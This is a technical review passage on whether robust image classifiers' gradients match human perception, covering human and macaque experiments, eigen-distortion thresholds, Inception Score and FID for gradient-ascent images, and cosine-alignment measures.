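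Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a classifier only close to real photographs and leaves the category boundaries free elsewhere. That is probably part of the explanation, but people also recognised the results of changes of length 30, which lie far outside the neighbourhood that training at 3 covers. The kind of training may also matter. Reznik and colleagues tested classifiers trained against perturbations that limit the change to each pixel value. Gaziv and colleagues mainly used classifiers trained against perturbations that limit the total length, and found that the per-pixel kind guided targeted changes much less effectively. The two results are compatible, because following a robust classifier's gradient towards "cat" can produce something cat-like even if the classifier also accepts as cats many other pictures that people would reject.

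### Enhanced pictures help people learn

If a robust classifier's gradient contains information about what makes a category recognisable, altering a photograph along it towards the correct category should make the photograph easier to recognise. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues tested this in *L-WISE* (2024) with photographs of 16 kinds of animal, each shown for 17 milliseconds. People named 75% of the original photographs correctly and 84% of those enhanced with a budget of 20. Three ordinary image-enhancement methods had no significant effect on accuracy, although on average they changed the pictures more.

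To enhance an image, Talbot and colleagues looked for the change within the budget that maximises

$$L_{\text{correct}}(x+\delta) - \frac{\alpha}{|C|-1}\sum_{c \neq \text{correct}} L_c(x+\delta),$$

where $L_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $|C|$ is the number of classes. For the animals they set $\alpha = 0$, which gives plain logit ascent. For categories that are harder to tell apart they set $\alpha = 1$. This subtracts the average logit of the other classes, much as the probability gradient does.

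The harder categories were four species of moth, four types of skin lesion and two types of colon tissue. Beginners learned them by guessing and then seeing the right answer. In most experiments, the categories had arbitrary Greek names. The first training images were strongly enhanced, and the enhancement was then gradually reduced to zero. The final test used only unaltered images. This design avoids much of the trouble with forced choice, because participants can't guess from an arbitrary name what a category looks like, and any benefit from the enhancement has to carry over to unaltered images.

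The full method also selects easier images at the start of training, so Talbot and colleagues tested the parts separately in two of the tasks:

| Training images | Moths, test accuracy | Skin lesions, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, random selection | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, strong to weak | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced, same images in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Easier selection, shuffled order, no enhancement | 58% | 45% |
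| Full method | 60% | 47% |

Guessing gives 25% accuracy in both tasks. The paper's headline gains of 33–72% are relative increases in the margin above chance, so the gains in percentage points are smaller. Training with the full method also took 20–23% less time. Enhancement alone produced most of the improvement in accuracy, as did showing easier photographs alone, and combining the two added little. For the skin lesions, enhancement in shuffled order had no significant effect, so fading the enhancement gradually seems to matter.

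These results show that people can learn from the changes. Because the control group trained on unaltered images, the results do not show whether a standard classifier's changes would also help. Talbot and colleagues also report that strong enhancement made pictures of benign moles look alike, as smooth, uniform blobs, a side effect that a naming test would not detect. This brings out a real difference from melanoma, which tends to be irregular, but it hides how varied benign moles are.

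### Neurons respond to changes that people barely see

Researchers can also measure how neurons respond to altered images. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of macaque monkeys, the last stage of the brain pathway for recognising objects. On the first day they recorded responses to more than 10,000 photographs, typically at about ten sites, and fitted a robust ResNet-50 to predict them. Overnight, they used the network's gradient to alter new photographs so that activity would rise at chosen sites, or in a chosen pattern across sites, and otherwise stay the same. The next day they showed the monkeys the original and altered photographs.

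The altered photographs typically shifted activity in the intended direction by 2.7 standard deviations of the normal response to photographs. This was 2.6 times the size of the unintended shift, or 4.9 times when the team first averaged over images. The network had predicted stronger and cleaner effects than the team measured. The changes to the photographs were nearly imperceptible to the naked eye, so a network that is good at guiding changes in neural activity may not be good at guiding changes in what people report.

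The study did not use a standard classifier as a guide, but *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust one. Both networks predicted the responses of macaque neurons to ordinary photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network's gradients to turn each of ten photographs into a series of 11 pictures meant to raise or lower a neuron's firing in even steps. In one monkey, the correlation between intended and measured firing was 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the standard one. In a second monkey, the figures were 0.711 and 0.308. Each figure is an average over only five recording sites, but the difference is large and appears in both animals. According to *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, networks that fail at such control tend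 to change very fine detail in the image, which is less effective at driving neurons. That fits the speckle in the gradient maps of standard classifiers.

### One gradient or two thousand

Each of these experiments tests many input gradients together, since a picture made in 2,000 steps depends on 2,000 of them. A classifier could have a meaningless gradient at the original photograph and still produce a recognisable cat if its later gradients made up for the first.

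The outcome also depends on the pixel budget, which limits how much the image can change. With a tiny budget, people keep naming the original animal whichever network guides the change. A budget of 130 is large enough to reach a typical photograph of a real cat, so even mixing two photographs would succeed. The differences between networks appear between these extremes, so a success rate means little without the budget. Plotting the rate against the budget, as Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo did, is much more informative than giving one percentage.

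McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, fitted networks to existing brain scans of people looking at photographs. They then changed each photograph in a single step of length 5, along the gradient at the original photograph, to shift the response that one network predicted. Steps computed from standard networks mostly failed to shift other networks' predictions, but steps computed from robust networks did shift them. This suggests that robust networks share gradient directions even at the original photograph. However, the study measured only networks' responses to the altered photographs, not people's brain responses.

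### Predicting which changes people can detect

An older method tests directions at the original photograph with human observers. Instead of asking what a changed picture looks like, the experimenter measures how large a change must be before people can detect it. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, start from a model that turns an image $x$ into a list of responses $f(x)$, with equal random noise on each response. The model's sensitivity to small changes is then given by the matrix

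$$J(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x},$$

and a small change $u$ shifts the responses by $\sqrt{u^\top J u}$. The eigenvector of $J$ with the largest eigenvalue is the change that should be easiest to notice, and the one with the smallest eigenvalue the hardest. If $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue, the predicted threshold for detection is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$.

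Take an image of two pixels and a model with two responses, $f_1 = 2(x_1 + x_2)$ and $f_2 = \tfrac12(x_1 - x_2)$. Then

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \\ 2 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4.25 & 3.75 \\ 3.75 & 4.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Brightening both pixels equally is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 8, and brightening one while darkening the other by the same amount is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.5. Since $\sqrt{8/0.5} = 4$, the model predicts that a viewer's detection threshold for the second change is four times the threshold for the first. Thresholds of 0.02 and 0.08 would confirm this prediction, while a threshold of 0.02 for both changes would contradict it.

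In the special case where the model's only response is one logit with input gradient $g$, we have $J = g g^\top$, and the most noticeable change should be along $g$. Because $u$ and $-u$ always give the same sensitivity, the method can test whether people are sensitive to changes along a direction, but not whether following that direction makes a dog look more or less like a cat.

For a real photograph, $J$ is too large to store, so Berardino and colleagues found its extreme eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying random noise by $J$, which can be done without constructing the full matrix. They added these patterns to six photographs. Observers saw the original and the altered version for one second each, in random order, and chose the more distorted one. The strength of each pattern varied over 120 trials, and the threshold was the strength at which an observer was right 75% of the time.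 A model's score is the average logarithm of the ratio between two thresholds, that of the pattern it predicts is hardest to see divided by that of the pattern it predicts is easiest. A high score means that people also find the first pattern much harder to see than the second.

In VGG16, a standard object classifier, early layers predicted people's thresholds better than deep layers did. A model of early vision with 12 parameters predicted them better than any VGG16 layer did. It also did better than a network with 436,908 parameters, although that network had predicted people's ratings of distorted images slightly better (a correlation of 0.86 against 0.82). A model can therefore fit human judgments of common distortions well and still be wrong about which changes people notice most.

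Berardino and colleagues tested no adversarially trained networks. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, extended the method to compare many models at once and included some. Write $d_n(u)$ for the sensitivity of model $n$ to a change $u$. Their method looks for the two changes $u$ and $v$ that make the models disagree most about relative visibility:

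$$\max_{u,v}\; \operatorname{Var}_n\!\left[\log \frac{d_n(u)}{d_n(v)}\right].$$

Observers then need to judge only these two "principal distortions" for each photograph, however many models are compared. The earlier method would require twenty distortions per photograph for ten models.

Feather and colleagues computed the two distortions for standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and an older network, AlexNet. The distortions differed by training rather than by architecture. Most layers of the standard networks were more sensitive to a pattern resembling unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to smooth patches of colour and shading around edges. Feather and colleagues did not measure human thresholds for these patterns, so the experiment does not show which group of networks is closer to people. Even with those thresholds,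 the comparison would be approximate, because the predictions are exact only for infinitesimal changes, and a change large enough for people to detect may be too large for the predictions to be accurate.

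## Automatic scores for images generated by gradient ascent

Experiments with people are slow, so most researchers who generate images with a classifier use other networks to score the results. They produce a large set of images by gradient ascent and compute one score for the whole set. Santurkar and colleagues, for example, scored 50,000 images per dataset, divided equally among the classes. The score depends on the classifier's gradients, but also on the starting images, the ascent settings and the network used for scoring.

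### From a starting image to a scored set

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a target class $y$ and a starting image $x_0$, which can be noise, a blurry random picture or an unrelated photograph.
2. Compute the gradient of an objective at the current image. The objective is usually the log probability or the logit of class $y$.
3. Move the image a distance $\eta$ along this gradient. Some versions also add a little random noise.
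4. If the image is now farther than $\epsilon$ from $x_0$, pull it back to that distance.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and keep the last image.
6. Do this for many starting images and all classes, then score the set.

Apart from the optional noise, steps 2 to 4 are PGD.

On CIFAR-10, Santurkar and colleagues took 60 steps of length 0.5 and limited the total change to 30, which is 60 times the size of the perturbations used in training. The limit had no effect, because 60 such steps cannot add up to more than 30. On ImageNet, they took 60 steps of length 1 with a limit of 40. They drew their blurry starting images from Gaussian distributions fitted to each class. For ImageNet, they shrank the photographs by a factor of four before fitting. The starting images already have roughly the colours and layout of the class before gradient ascent begins.

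### The Inception Score and the classifier score

The Inception Score dates from 2016 and takes its name from Inception, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet. For each generated image $x_i$, Inception gives a probability $p(k \mid x_i)$ for every class $k$. Let $p(k)$ be the average of these probabilities over all $n$ images. Then

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_k p(k \mid x_i)\log\frac{p(k \mid x_i)}{p(k)}\right).$$

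The score is high if Inception gives one class a high probability for each image and the set as a whole covers many classes. It ranges from 1 to the number of classes. Suppose there are only two classes, cat and dog, and Inception classifies half of the images as cats and half as dogs. If it gives every image a probability of 90% for its class, the score is 1.44. If it gives 100%, the score is 2, the maximum. A set in which every image gets 100% for cat scores 1, and so does a set in which every image gets 50% for each class.

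The formula contains no target classes. A classifier that produced dogs when asked for cats and cats when asked for dogs would lose nothing. A classifier score does check the target. It is the share of images that a separate classifier $h$, which played no part in the ascent, assigns to the intended class $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k h_k(x_i) = y_i\big].$$

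The network that scores the images has to be separate from the classifier that guides the gradient ascent. The procedure maximises the guiding classifier's output, so scores from that classifier would count almost every image as a success. Using a separate network helps only partly, because changes that fool one network often fool others too.

### FID

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the generated images with real ones. It uses Inception's internal activations, called features, instead of its answers. One computes the features of both sets, summarises each set by its mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and takes the distance between two Gaussian distributions with those values:

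$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is better. With a single feature, suppose the real images follow $N(0,1)$ and the generated ones have mean 1 and variance 4. The means contribute $(0-1)^2 = 1$ and the spreads contribute $1 + 4 - 2\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 1$, so the FID is 2. Either a wrong average or a wrong amount of variety raises the distance.

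The FID depends only on the mean and covariance of each set's features. If the feature were exactly $-1$ for half of the generated images and $+1$ for the other half, its mean would be 0 and its variance 1, so the FID from $N(0,1)$ would be zero even though the two distributions are very different.

### Scores from 2019 to 2026

In 2019, Santurkar and colleagues compared their robust ImageNet classifier with BigGAN, the leading image generator of the time. The classifier's images had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN's and 331.9 for real photographs. BigGAN did better on FID, where lower is better, with 7.4 against the classifier's 36.0. The images also differed in size (224 pixels across for the classifier, 256 for BigGAN), which matters because BigGAN's Inception Score was only 166.5 at 128 pixels. On CIFAR-10, the classifier's Inception Score was 7.5, behind BigGAN's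 9.22.

Two later papers raised the CIFAR-10 scores by treating the classifier as an energy-based model, in which images with low energy are probable. The energy of an image $x$ with label $y$ is minus the logit, $E(x,y) = -f_y(x)$, and the energy of the image alone is $E(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$. The cross-entropy loss is therefore $E(x,y) - E(x)$. In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) found that adversarial training consistently lowers $E(x,y)$ around real images but leaves $E(x)$ fluctuating. They therefore dropped $E(x)$ and generated images by increasing the logit alone. They also trained a network with attacks on the logit and an extra loss that treats generated images as negative examples. This network reached an Inception Score of 8.80 and an FID of 38.24, against 7.50 and 60.90 for ordinary adversarial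 training. Since the training and the direction of ascent changed together, the improvement could come from either.

In *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded the CIFAR-10 network that Santurkar and colleagues had used and raised its Inception Score to 9.80 by changing only the image-generation procedure.

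The strongest recent results come from dual adversarial training, which Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* and first released in 2025. It belongs to the family of joint energy-based models, which learn to classify images and to model their distribution at once, and which Chang Ortega and colleagues test for human alignment. Training starts from an ordinary robust classifier. In a short second stage, the network continues its adversarial training and also learns to tell real images from fakes. To make a fake, the method takes an unrelated photograph and changes it by $T$ steps of gradient ascent on the network's own logit. The added loss is

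$$-\log\sigma(-E(x_{\text{real}})) - \log\big(1-\sigma(-E(x_T))\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

| CIFAR-10 | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues, adversarial training | 7.5 | – |
| Zhu and colleagues, adversarial training | 7.50 | 60.90 |
| Zhu and colleagues, joint training, logit ascent | 8.80 | 38.24 |
| Wang and colleagues, the 2019 network, new settings | 9.26 | 56.72 |
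| Wang and colleagues, the 2019 network, new settings and objective | 9.80 | 55.91 |
| Yin and colleagues, adversarial training | 9.58 | 28.41 |
| Yin and colleagues, dual adversarial training | 9.86 | 7.57 |

On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues applied the second stage to three robust classifiers:

| ImageNet, 256 pixels | Steps | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 13 | 286.2 | 15.12 |
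| ResNet-50, dual | 14 | 319.3 | 5.28 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 12 | 260.2 | 37.33 |
| Wide ResNet, dual | 19 | 358.0 | 4.94 |
| ConvNeXt, adversarial training | 0 | 27.3 | 44.46 |
| ConvNeXt, dual | 36 | 310.2 | 3.29 |

An FID of 3.29 is far better than the 36.0 of 2019 and better than BigGAN's best. Dedicated generators have also improved, and the current level is an FID of 1.11, reported in *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026). *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) presents another joint method, which is meant to bring the energies of real, generated and adversarial images closer together. It mainly improves robustness, and its image quality is close to that of earlier joint models.

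Robustness alone does not guarantee a low FID. On CIFAR-10, dual training with 40 steps lowered the FID from 28.41 to 9.12, while accuracy under attack stayed at about 75.7%. Using 50 steps lowered the FID further, to 7.57, but also reduced accuracy by about one percentage point both with and without attacks. Among the adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the Wide ResNet was more robust than the ResNet-50 (45.9% against 40.0% accuracy under attack), yet its FID was more than twice as high.

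### The Inception Score rewards what the ascent optimises

Gradient ascent pushes an image towards a confident classification, and the Inception Score measures how confident another classifier is. Santurkar and colleagues used this to explain their mixed result in 2019. Their samples are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between networks, so Inception is likely to classify them with high confidence whether or not they look real. BigGAN was trained to make images that a second network could not distinguish from photographs, which FID rewards more directly.

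The ImageNet results of Yin and colleagues include something close to a control, the adversarially trained ConvNeXt with zero steps of ascent, whose scores apparently describe the unaltered starting photographs. These photographs show things outside the ImageNet classes, and they have an Inception Score of 27.3 and an FID of 44.46. Twelve steps of ascent guided by the Wide ResNet raised the Inception Score almost tenfold, to 260.2, but lowered the FID only to 37.33. After dual training, the same architecture reached an Inception Score of 358.0, higher than the 331.9 that Santurkar and colleagues measured for real photographs. The two teams used different image sizes and perhaps different code, but a score that can be higher for generated images than for real ones does not measure realism.

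Training for classifier confidence can improve FID as well as Inception Score. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach* compared two losses in its ablation of a dedicated generator, one based on classification and one based on telling real images from fakes. Early in training, the classification loss raised Inception Score more and the other loss lowered FID faster, but later the classification loss improved both scores.

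### FID depends on its features and on the number of images

The FID formula works with any network that turns inputs into features. *RGDM* (2026) replaces Inception with a network trained on graphs to score synthetic graph nodes. An FID therefore always depends on how one network represents the images. Inception is a standard classifier, and its features can shift with changes that people barely see, or stay the same when something looks wrong. *AdvFD* (2026) trained image generators to match Fréchet statistics directly and found that a fixed set of features does not capture some differences between real and generated images. Letting the features adapt during training revealed these differences, and the generators then improved even when measured with features not used in training.

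FID also depends on the number of images. It should be zero for two samples of real images from the same source, but *Multimodal Taxonomic Conditioning for Generative Plankton Imagery* (2026) measured an FID of 10.98 between two separate samples of 3,000 real plankton images. Inception's 2,048 features have a covariance matrix with about two million distinct entries, and 3,000 images give only a rough estimate of it. Errors in the estimates do not cancel, because any difference between the two samples increases the distance. A classifier scored on 3,000 images can therefore look much worse than an equally good one scored on 50,000.

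FID also ignores the target class unless one computes it separately for each class. Yin and colleagues did so in an experiment that bears more directly on perceptual alignment, because it starts from photographs of the classes. They altered training images towards other classes and compared the results with real images of the target class. RATIO, an earlier robust classifier that also learned to be unsure about unrelated photographs, needed changes of length 8 to reach a confidence of 0.89, with an average class-wise FID of 43.18. The dual network was about equally confident after changes of length 4, and its FID was 25.53. Comparing the two at similar confidence prevents a classifier from scoring better just because it is more certain. However, the confidence still came from the classifier under test, and using a separate network would have been a stricter test.

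### One network with several samplers

Wang and colleagues give the clearest evidence of how much the procedure contributes, because they kept both the 2019 network and its objective, the log probability. Using 20 steps of length 1, a limit of 6 and a little noise, they raised the Inception Score from 7.5 to 9.26. Differences in scoring code may account for part of this rise, but it is larger than the one Zhu and colleagues obtained by changing both the training and the objective.

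They then varied the objective. All three of their main versions follow a gradient of the form

$$g = \nabla f_y + c\sum_j p_j \nabla f_j ,$$

where $p_j$ is the classifier's probability for class $j$. With $c=-1$ this is the gradient of the log probability, with $c=0$ it is the logit gradient, and with $c=1$ the ascent also tries to make the image more probable regardless of class. The Inception Scores were 9.26, 9.77 and 9.80. The last two are indistinguishable, since the standard deviation is about 0.1.

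Dropping the second term brings back the problem that Srinivas and Fleuret found with logits. Adding the same function $h(x)$ to every logit changes no prediction, but it adds $(1+c)\nabla h$ to this gradient, so the gradient is unaffected only when $c=-1$.

The Inception Score also depended on the number of steps, peaking at around 30 to 40 and getting slightly worse beyond that. In theory, the noise added at each step should have size $\sqrt{2\eta}$, but that much noise ruined the images, and the best size was about 0.01. The procedure is thus tuned for good scores, and its images are not faithful samples from any distribution that the classifier defines.

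The starting images also affect the score. Yin and colleagues reached their CIFAR-10 FID of 7.57 by starting from unrelated photographs, while a network they trained to start from uniform noise reached only 13.72. A photograph already has natural edges, textures and lighting, so the classifier doesn't have to supply them. However, remnants of the original background stay visible in the results.

*Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (2026) cites the low FID of dual adversarial training as evidence that the usual noisy sampler had been limiting the performance of joint models. That is plausible, but dual training changed the loss as well as the sampler, so we can't tell from the FID which change was responsible.

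### Recognisable images without robust training

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) describes the changes produced by plain gradient ascent on a standard classifier as "imperceptible and meaningless". In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) obtained recognisable volcanoes, city views and national flags from networks that had no robust training. They used CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions by turning both into lists of numbers, and changed an image until its list resembled that of a caption.

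Their main device is to write the image as a sum of components at many resolutions, from a single pixel up to 224 × 224, all enlarged to full size:

$$I = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big).$$

The ascent changes all components $P_r$ at once. Each of its 100 steps averages over three CLIP models and 32 randomly shifted and noisy copies of the image. Extra captions with negative weights discourage unwanted content, such as written text. In an ablation, changing the pixels directly gave the usual noise-like patterns. Adding the shifts, noise and extra models gave some structure, but only the version with components at many resolutions gave coherent pictures. The evidence is example images, with no Inception Score or FID.

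A small example shows why using several resolutions helps. A row of four pixels has gradient $(1.1, -0.9, 1.1, -0.9)$, which is speckle of size 1 plus an overall brightening of 0.1. Leaving out the $\tanh$, we can write the row as the sum of a one-pixel, a two-pixel and a four-pixel version, each stretched to full width. The gradient for the one-pixel version is the sum of all four numbers, 0.4. The gradient for each pixel of the two-pixel version is the sum of a pair, 0.2. A step in all three versions changes the row in proportion to $(1.7, -0.3, 1.7, -0.3)$. The speckle still has size 1, but the brightening has grown to 0.7. In a 224 × 224 image, the one-pixel version adds up the gradients of 50,176 pixels, so it amplifies broad structure far more.

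Fort and Whitaker conclude that ordinary networks contain hidden generative knowledge, and their results support part of this claim. The decomposition has no information about volcanoes, so whatever makes the picture a volcano must come from the CLIP gradients. But much of the smooth, natural look comes from the decomposition, which would favour broad structure with any gradient. Good pictures are therefore weak evidence that the raw input gradient is perceptually aligned, since the same CLIP models produce noise when the ascent changes pixels directly.

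Separating these contributions to a sampling score requires controls. Scoring the starting images gives a baseline from before the ascent. Running the same procedure with a standard classifier shows what score it reaches without robust gradients, and passing random gradients through the same smoothing would show how natural the smoothing alone makes an image.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to avoid the ascent altogether, by scoring the logit gradient $s = \nabla f_y$ at real images with

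$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12\|s\|_2^2 + \operatorname{Tr}(\nabla s)\big].$$

Up to a constant, this is half the average squared distance between $s$ and the true score of the data for that class, so lower values are better. The standard classifier scored 6.97, the adversarially trained one 2.83 and their jointly trained network 0.023. The two robust networks rank in the same order by Inception Score and FID. However, a network whose logits don't depend on the input has $s = 0$ everywhere and scores 0, better than all three, so the ranking may mostly reflect how small each network's gradients are.

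### When a fixed procedure ranks classifiers fairly

The sampler contributes to these scores, so they rank classifiers fairly only if it helps every classifier about equally. If every classifier gets the same starting images, objective, steps, limit and scoring network, any difference in scores must come from the classifiers, but the same procedure can still help some classifiers more than others.

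The best number of steps for one network can be too many for another, as the 0, 12, 13 and 36 steps in the results of Yin and colleagues suggest. Using the same number for every network would favour some of them, but tuning it for each network means they are no longer compared under the same procedure. Changing the sampler can also reverse which network scores higher. Wang and colleagues used two samplers to compare two robust networks trained without labels, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. With PGD, the smaller network had the higher Inception Score, 5.85 against 5.37. With a sampler that pushes the images in a batch apart from one another, the larger network scored higher, 9.61 against 8.68. The smaller network had the better FID with both samplers, but the gap shrank from 69 points to 4.

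Training can also favour one procedure. Dual adversarial training trains the network on images made by nearly the same ascent that later produces the scored images, and Yin and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best FID for evaluation. Both choices are sensible for building a generator, but they give the network an unfair advantage when the scores are used to compare gradients.

Even if a score ranks classifiers fairly by their generated images, the ranking may not hold for their gradients at ordinary photographs. Yin and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, their training gives the correct class the logit $\log p(y \mid x)$ at every real image. If the label is certain, this is 0 for all real images of the class, so the logit is constant along the data manifold and its gradient there has no component along the manifold. Such a network could still generate excellent images,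 because its logit would rise on the way from an unrelated picture to the manifold. Real networks fall short of this ideal, but it shows that a network can have a very good FID even if its gradient at a photograph contains no information about how to turn that photograph into another realistic image of the same class.

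## Cosine similarity between the gradient and a reference direction

A more direct measure than scoring generated images takes the gradient at a photograph and compares it with a reference direction, a vector chosen to represent the right way to change that photograph. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between the two. For a gradient $g$ and a reference $r$,

$$\cos(g,r) = \frac{\langle g, r\rangle}{\|g\|_2\,\|r\|_2}, \qquad \langle g, r\rangle = \sum_i g_i r_i .$$

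The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Their lengths have no effect, so a classifier cannot improve its cosine just by having small gradients. Unlike the comparison with ClickMe maps, the cosine uses the sign and colour channel of every value. The only difficult step is choosing $r$.

### How large a cosine arises by chance

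In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. To see how nearly, rotate the space so that the reference lies along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and for large $d$ a single coordinate roughly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. Its mean absolute value is therefore

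$$\mathbb{E}\,|\cos| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}} .$$

The chance level is 0.014 for a CIFAR-10 image ($d = 3{,}072$) and 0.002 for a colour image 224 pixels across ($d = 150{,}528$). An average absolute cosine of 0.04 on CIFAR-10 is thus almost three times the chance level. It is still small in that only 0.16% of the gradient's squared length lies along the reference, a share given by the squared cosine.

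If a measure keeps the sign of the cosine, random directions average to zero, so over thousands of images even an average of 0.01 is hard to explain by chance. Many measures drop the sign, and the formula can then be misleading because neither photographs nor gradients are random directions. Most of the variation in a photograph is in broad, smooth patterns. The gradient of a standard classifier is mostly fine speckle, which is close to perpendicular to anything smooth, so its absolute cosine with a photograph can be below the chance level. If a gradient and a photograph both varied only in the same 100 broad patterns, 100 would replace $d$ in the formula and chance alone would give 0.08. A classifier with smoother gradients can therefore get a higher absolute cosine even if its gradients are unrelated to the particular photograph. A fairer baseline would compare the gradient at one photograph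 with the reference for another, much as Linsley and colleagues correlated players' maps of different images.

### The input image as the reference

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, started from the observation that in a robust classifier's gradient map one can often make out the image itself. They therefore used the image as the reference. For the logit $f$ of the predicted class, they defined the alignment as

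$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla f(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2} = \|x\|_2\,|\cos(x, \nabla f(x))| .$$

This alignment is not divided by the length of $x$, so it is a distance in pixel space, and an image with larger pixel values can have a larger alignment at the same angle to the gradient.

The reason for this choice is clearest with a linear classifier that answers "cat" if $\langle x, w\rangle$ is positive and "dog" otherwise. Its gradient is $w$, and the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is $|\langle x,w\rangle|/\|w\|_2$, which is also the alignment. The classifier is therefore more robust at $x$ exactly when its gradient is better aligned with $x$.

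The same holds for a much larger family of networks. A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If the network has no biases, meaning no constants added to the sums, then multiplying the input by a positive number $a$ multiplies every intermediate value by $a$, and so $f(ax) = a f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $a$ and setting $a = 1$ gives

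$$\langle x, \nabla f(x)\rangle = f(x).$$

The alignment of a classifier with a single output $f$, whose sign decides the class, is then $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$. This is the linearised distance to the decision boundary, which is what the distance would be if the gradient stayed constant along the way. With several classes, the identity holds for the predicted class's logit minus the logit of the class whose boundary is closest.

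For example, at the two-pixel image $x = (3,1)$, the function $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ has output $5 - 2 = 3$ and gradient $(1,2) - (1,-1) = (0,3)$. The alignment is $|3\cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 3|/3 = 1$. Lowering the second pixel by 1 gives $(3,0)$, where the output is 0, so the boundary is at a distance of 1, which matches the alignment.

For such networks, robustness and alignment with the input necessarily rise together because they are the same quantity. The alignment depends only on the output and the length of the gradient. A gradient concentrated on the dog's face and one concentrated on the grass therefore have the same alignment if the outputs and lengths are the same, although people would rate the two gradient maps very differently.

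Real networks have biases, which add a term $\beta$ to the identity, so that $f(x) = \langle x, \nabla f(x)\rangle + \beta$. The linearised distance can then exceed the alignment by up to $|\beta|/\|\nabla f\|_2$, and whether the two are still correlated must be tested experimentally. Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven settings. They made the networks robust to different degrees by penalising the squared length of the loss gradient, and estimated the distance to the boundary with three attacks on 1,000 images per network.

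On ImageNet, the median alignment rose clearly with the median robustness. On MNIST it also rose, but then levelled off at around the point where the biases began to contribute much more to the networks' outputs. For individual images, the linearised distance and the alignment were highly correlated on MNIST, but Etmann and colleagues saw no correlation in any of the ImageNet networks. The alignment can therefore be used to rank ImageNet networks by robustness, but not to tell which photographs are hard to attack.

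They also found that the median signed value of $\langle x, \nabla f\rangle/\|\nabla f\|_2$ on ImageNet was about zero. The gradient for the predicted class pointed away from the image about as often as towards it, so if the outlines of the dog reappear in the gradient map, they appear as a photographic negative about half the time. Alignment rose because these values spread further on both sides of zero, which is visible only because the definition takes the absolute value.

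### Pixel scales and matched filters

The alignment also depends on the scale used for pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a four-pixel image with one white pixel and three black ones is $(1,0,0,0)$, and a gradient of $(1,0,0,0)$ has a cosine of 1 with it. On a scale from −1 to 1, which many researchers use, the same image is $(1,-1,-1,-1)$, and its cosine with the same gradient is 0.5. For a gradient of $(0,-1,-1,-1)$, which is zero at the white pixel, the cosine rises from 0 to 0.87. Etmann and colleagues mention this dependence, along with a related problem on digits. Where the image is exactly zero, the gradient adds nothing to the inner product, so a nonzero gradient in the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8 does not raise the alignment.

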